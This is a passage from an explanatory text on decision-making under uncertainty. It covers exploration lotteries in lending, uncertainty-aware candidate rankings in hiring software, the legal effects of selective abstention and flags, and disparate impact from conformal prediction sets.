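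Compared with refusing, each loan gains an average of 0.78 units if the true rate is 98% and loses 1.2 if it is 80%. The two rates are equally likely, so lending to the first 100 people has an expected cost of 21 units. After those loans, the bank will almost certainly know which rate is right. If it is 98%, and another 1,000 people from the group apply, the bank gains a further 780 units. The experiment therefore has an expected cost of 21 units and an expected return of about 390 from the later loans.

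Wei's general solution works backwards from what the bank would do with more knowledge. Let m be the estimated repayment rate, n the number of outcomes behind the estimate, c the threshold the bank would use if it knew the true rate, and γ the weight it gives to the next applicant relative to this one. The value of going on is

V(n, m) = max{ m − c + γ[ m V(n+1, (nm+1)/(n+1)) + (1 − m) V(n+1, nm/(n+1)) ], 0 }.

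The term m − c is the expected gain or loss on the next loan. The part in square brackets is the value of what the bank will know after the borrower repays or defaults. This part is never negative, so the bank may lend even when m is below c. As outcomes accumulate, the bank learns less from each new one, and the lowest m it will accept rises towards c.

The policy can also permanently shut out a group of reliable borrowers that happened to begin with several defaults. If m falls too low, the bank stops lending to the group, receives no more outcomes, and so never starts again. Benson and Lepage found a less extreme version of this in hiring. Permanent exclusion results from discounting the future. Wei proves that a bank that aims for the best average result over an unlimited future, giving later applicants as much weight as earlier ones, should always keep some chance of lending.

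*Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (Wei, 2021) extends the policy to applicants who differ from one another. The extended policy estimates each person's chance of success and how much data supports the estimate, and it is more lenient when there is little data. Unfamiliar applicants would therefore get the benefit of the doubt, which a cautious lender with coarse categories denies them.

### Who pays for the experiment

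The calculations above count only the lender's losses, not the harm to borrowers who get a loan through the lottery and default. Wei allows the value of a loan to include the borrower's interests, but treats the harm of being refused as unknowable and sets it to zero.

If the lottery covers a band on both sides of the threshold, the bank would also refuse some people it would normally have accepted, and it would learn nothing from those refusals. A lottery that only adds acceptances yields more information and wrongs fewer people.

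If a court released 100 extra defendants who each had a 10% chance of committing a violent crime, it should expect about ten victims, none of whom agreed to an experiment. Knowles and colleagues accept that curiosity must stop before it causes undue harm. Experimenting is much safer in hiring, where an employer can put some rejected candidates back in the pool and interview them. This takes an hour of somebody's time and harms nobody. Lenders can similarly limit harm by starting with small loans, and courts by releasing people whose main risk is forgetting a hearing.

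The experiment mostly benefits later applicants, while today's borrowers bear the risk. This is easier to defend when they want to take part. An applicant who knows the terms and would otherwise get no loan will often be glad of the chance, provided the lender does not hide its estimate of the default risk.

### Showing recruiters how uncertain a ranking is

Many employers use hiring software that scores each candidate and shows the recruiter a ranked list. A candidate in 50th place may get an interview when one in 51st does not, even if the difference between their scores is meaningless. Nair, Vejsbjerg and colleagues (2025), in *Humble AI in the real-world*, tried to make the uncertainty in these rankings visible on a widely used hiring platform. Knowles co-wrote the paper, and the project is a direct attempt to put humble trust into practice.

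The researchers could get scores from the platform's model but could not inspect how it worked. They hid random parts of each candidate's profile and had the model score what was left, many times, which gave a range of scores for each person. They drew one of these scores at random for each candidate, ranked all the candidates, and repeated the process. This gave each candidate a rank set, which lists the places they might take and how often they took each one. For example, one person might come between 3rd and 6th nearly every time, and another anywhere from 5th to 400th.

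For 16 job listings, each with a pool of 1,000 candidates, they compared the top 50 by single score with the top 50 by average rank. By their figures, the two lists shared an average of about 14 people per listing. The lists had 41 people in common for a pharmaceutical warehouse job and none for a business development manager. For four of the listings, they had at most 4 in common, when two random lists would be expected to share 2 or 3.

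Nair and colleagues conclude that the usual ranking can be close to arbitrary. They may be right, but the method could also exaggerate the uncertainty. If a job requires a nursing qualification, hiding the qualification should change the candidate's score a lot, and that change is not evidence that the original score was wrong.

The researchers also ran a simulation with a known true ranking. As they added noise to the scores, rankings based on average rank stayed closer to the true ranking than rankings based on one noisy score. But the simulated scores scattered around each candidate's true quality, so averaging them was bound to help. If the real model underrates everyone with an unusual career, its scores for them will scatter around a figure that is too low, and averaging will not correct the error.

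Nobody can settle the matter with real candidates, because there is no record of who would have done well in the job. Nair and colleagues also found little research on the long-term results of hiring tools.

Ranking by average also tends to disadvantage candidates whose ranks are uncertain. A candidate who comes 1st in half the draws and 101st in the other half has an average rank of 51 and just misses the top 50, while one who always comes 40th gets in. The prototype therefore has a second list for candidates with very uncertain ranks, and recruiters can choose how many of these candidates to see.

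The researchers showed the prototype to 30 recruiters, human resources staff and policy makers in a half-day workshop. The participants liked the general idea, but one warned that recruiters might take the second list to mean that the candidates were doubtful, when the uncertainty was in the model's assessment of them. The researchers are considering merging the two lists. Participants also said that recruiters have little time for detailed reviews and would need training to use the tool. Nobody has yet tested whether recruiters would make better choices with it, and a workshop discussion can't show that.

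### People who are referred more often

A model's predictions are usually less certain for people on whom it has little data. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examines how this affects two designs. When uncertainty is above a set level, selective abstention hides the prediction from the decision maker, while selective friction shows it with a yellow flag. The paper applies British law to two hypothetical cases, credit and reoffending, and contains no new data.

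Under selective abstention, applicants with thin credit histories would wait longer and depend more on which officer they got. Sargeant and colleagues think this is unlikely to count as direct discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, since uncertainty is too loosely connected with race or sex. It could well be indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage. The deployer would then have to show that the rule was a proportionate way to reduce mistakes, which would be difficult if the deployer could have recalibrated the model or used a flag instead.

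Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag on legal grounds, because everyone goes through the same process and the officer keeps whatever information the prediction contains. They are less sure that it leads to better decisions. They worry most that the flag will put the officer off and lead to the refusal of an applicant whom the model tentatively favours. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin court required five written warnings with each risk report, but Sargeant and colleagues doubt that such warnings make judges much more sceptical.

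Whether abstention harms poorly documented applicants depends partly on what would happen to them without it. Suppose half of each of two groups would repay, but the bank knows less about the second group, so the scores of that group's repayers and defaulters are only half as far apart. The table applies Chow's rule to both groups at ten to one, with a review costing 0.5 units.

| | Well documented | Poorly documented |
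|---|---|---|
| Repayers refused with no review | 56% | 96% |
| Applicants reviewed, officer never wrong | 34% | 50% |
| Repayers refused, officer never wrong | 16% | 31% |
| Applicants reviewed, officer wrong 10% of the time | 15% | 11% |
| Repayers refused, officer wrong 10% of the time | 39% | 81% |

With a perfect officer, the second group is reviewed more often, as Sargeant and colleagues predict. The model approves fewer than 1% of that group's good applicants without a review, compared with 32% in the first group. Yet the second group gains more from the reviews, because a strict bank would otherwise refuse nearly all of its members. With a fallible officer, the bank reviews the second group less often, because most of its members fall below the new lower limit of 79% and are refused immediately. The bank then turns away four in five of the group's good applicants, which an auditor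 who looked only for excessive delays would miss.

Prediction sets can be unfair in a similar way. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) reports trials in which the sets improved people's accuracy more for some groups of cases than for others. Adjusting the sets to contain the right answer equally often for every group, as many researchers had recommended, made the disparity worse. The sets had to be longer for groups that are difficult for the model, and longer sets help people less. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues suggest making the sets about equally long for every group instead. This reduced the disparity in the trials, but it means that the right answer will be missing more often for the difficult groups.
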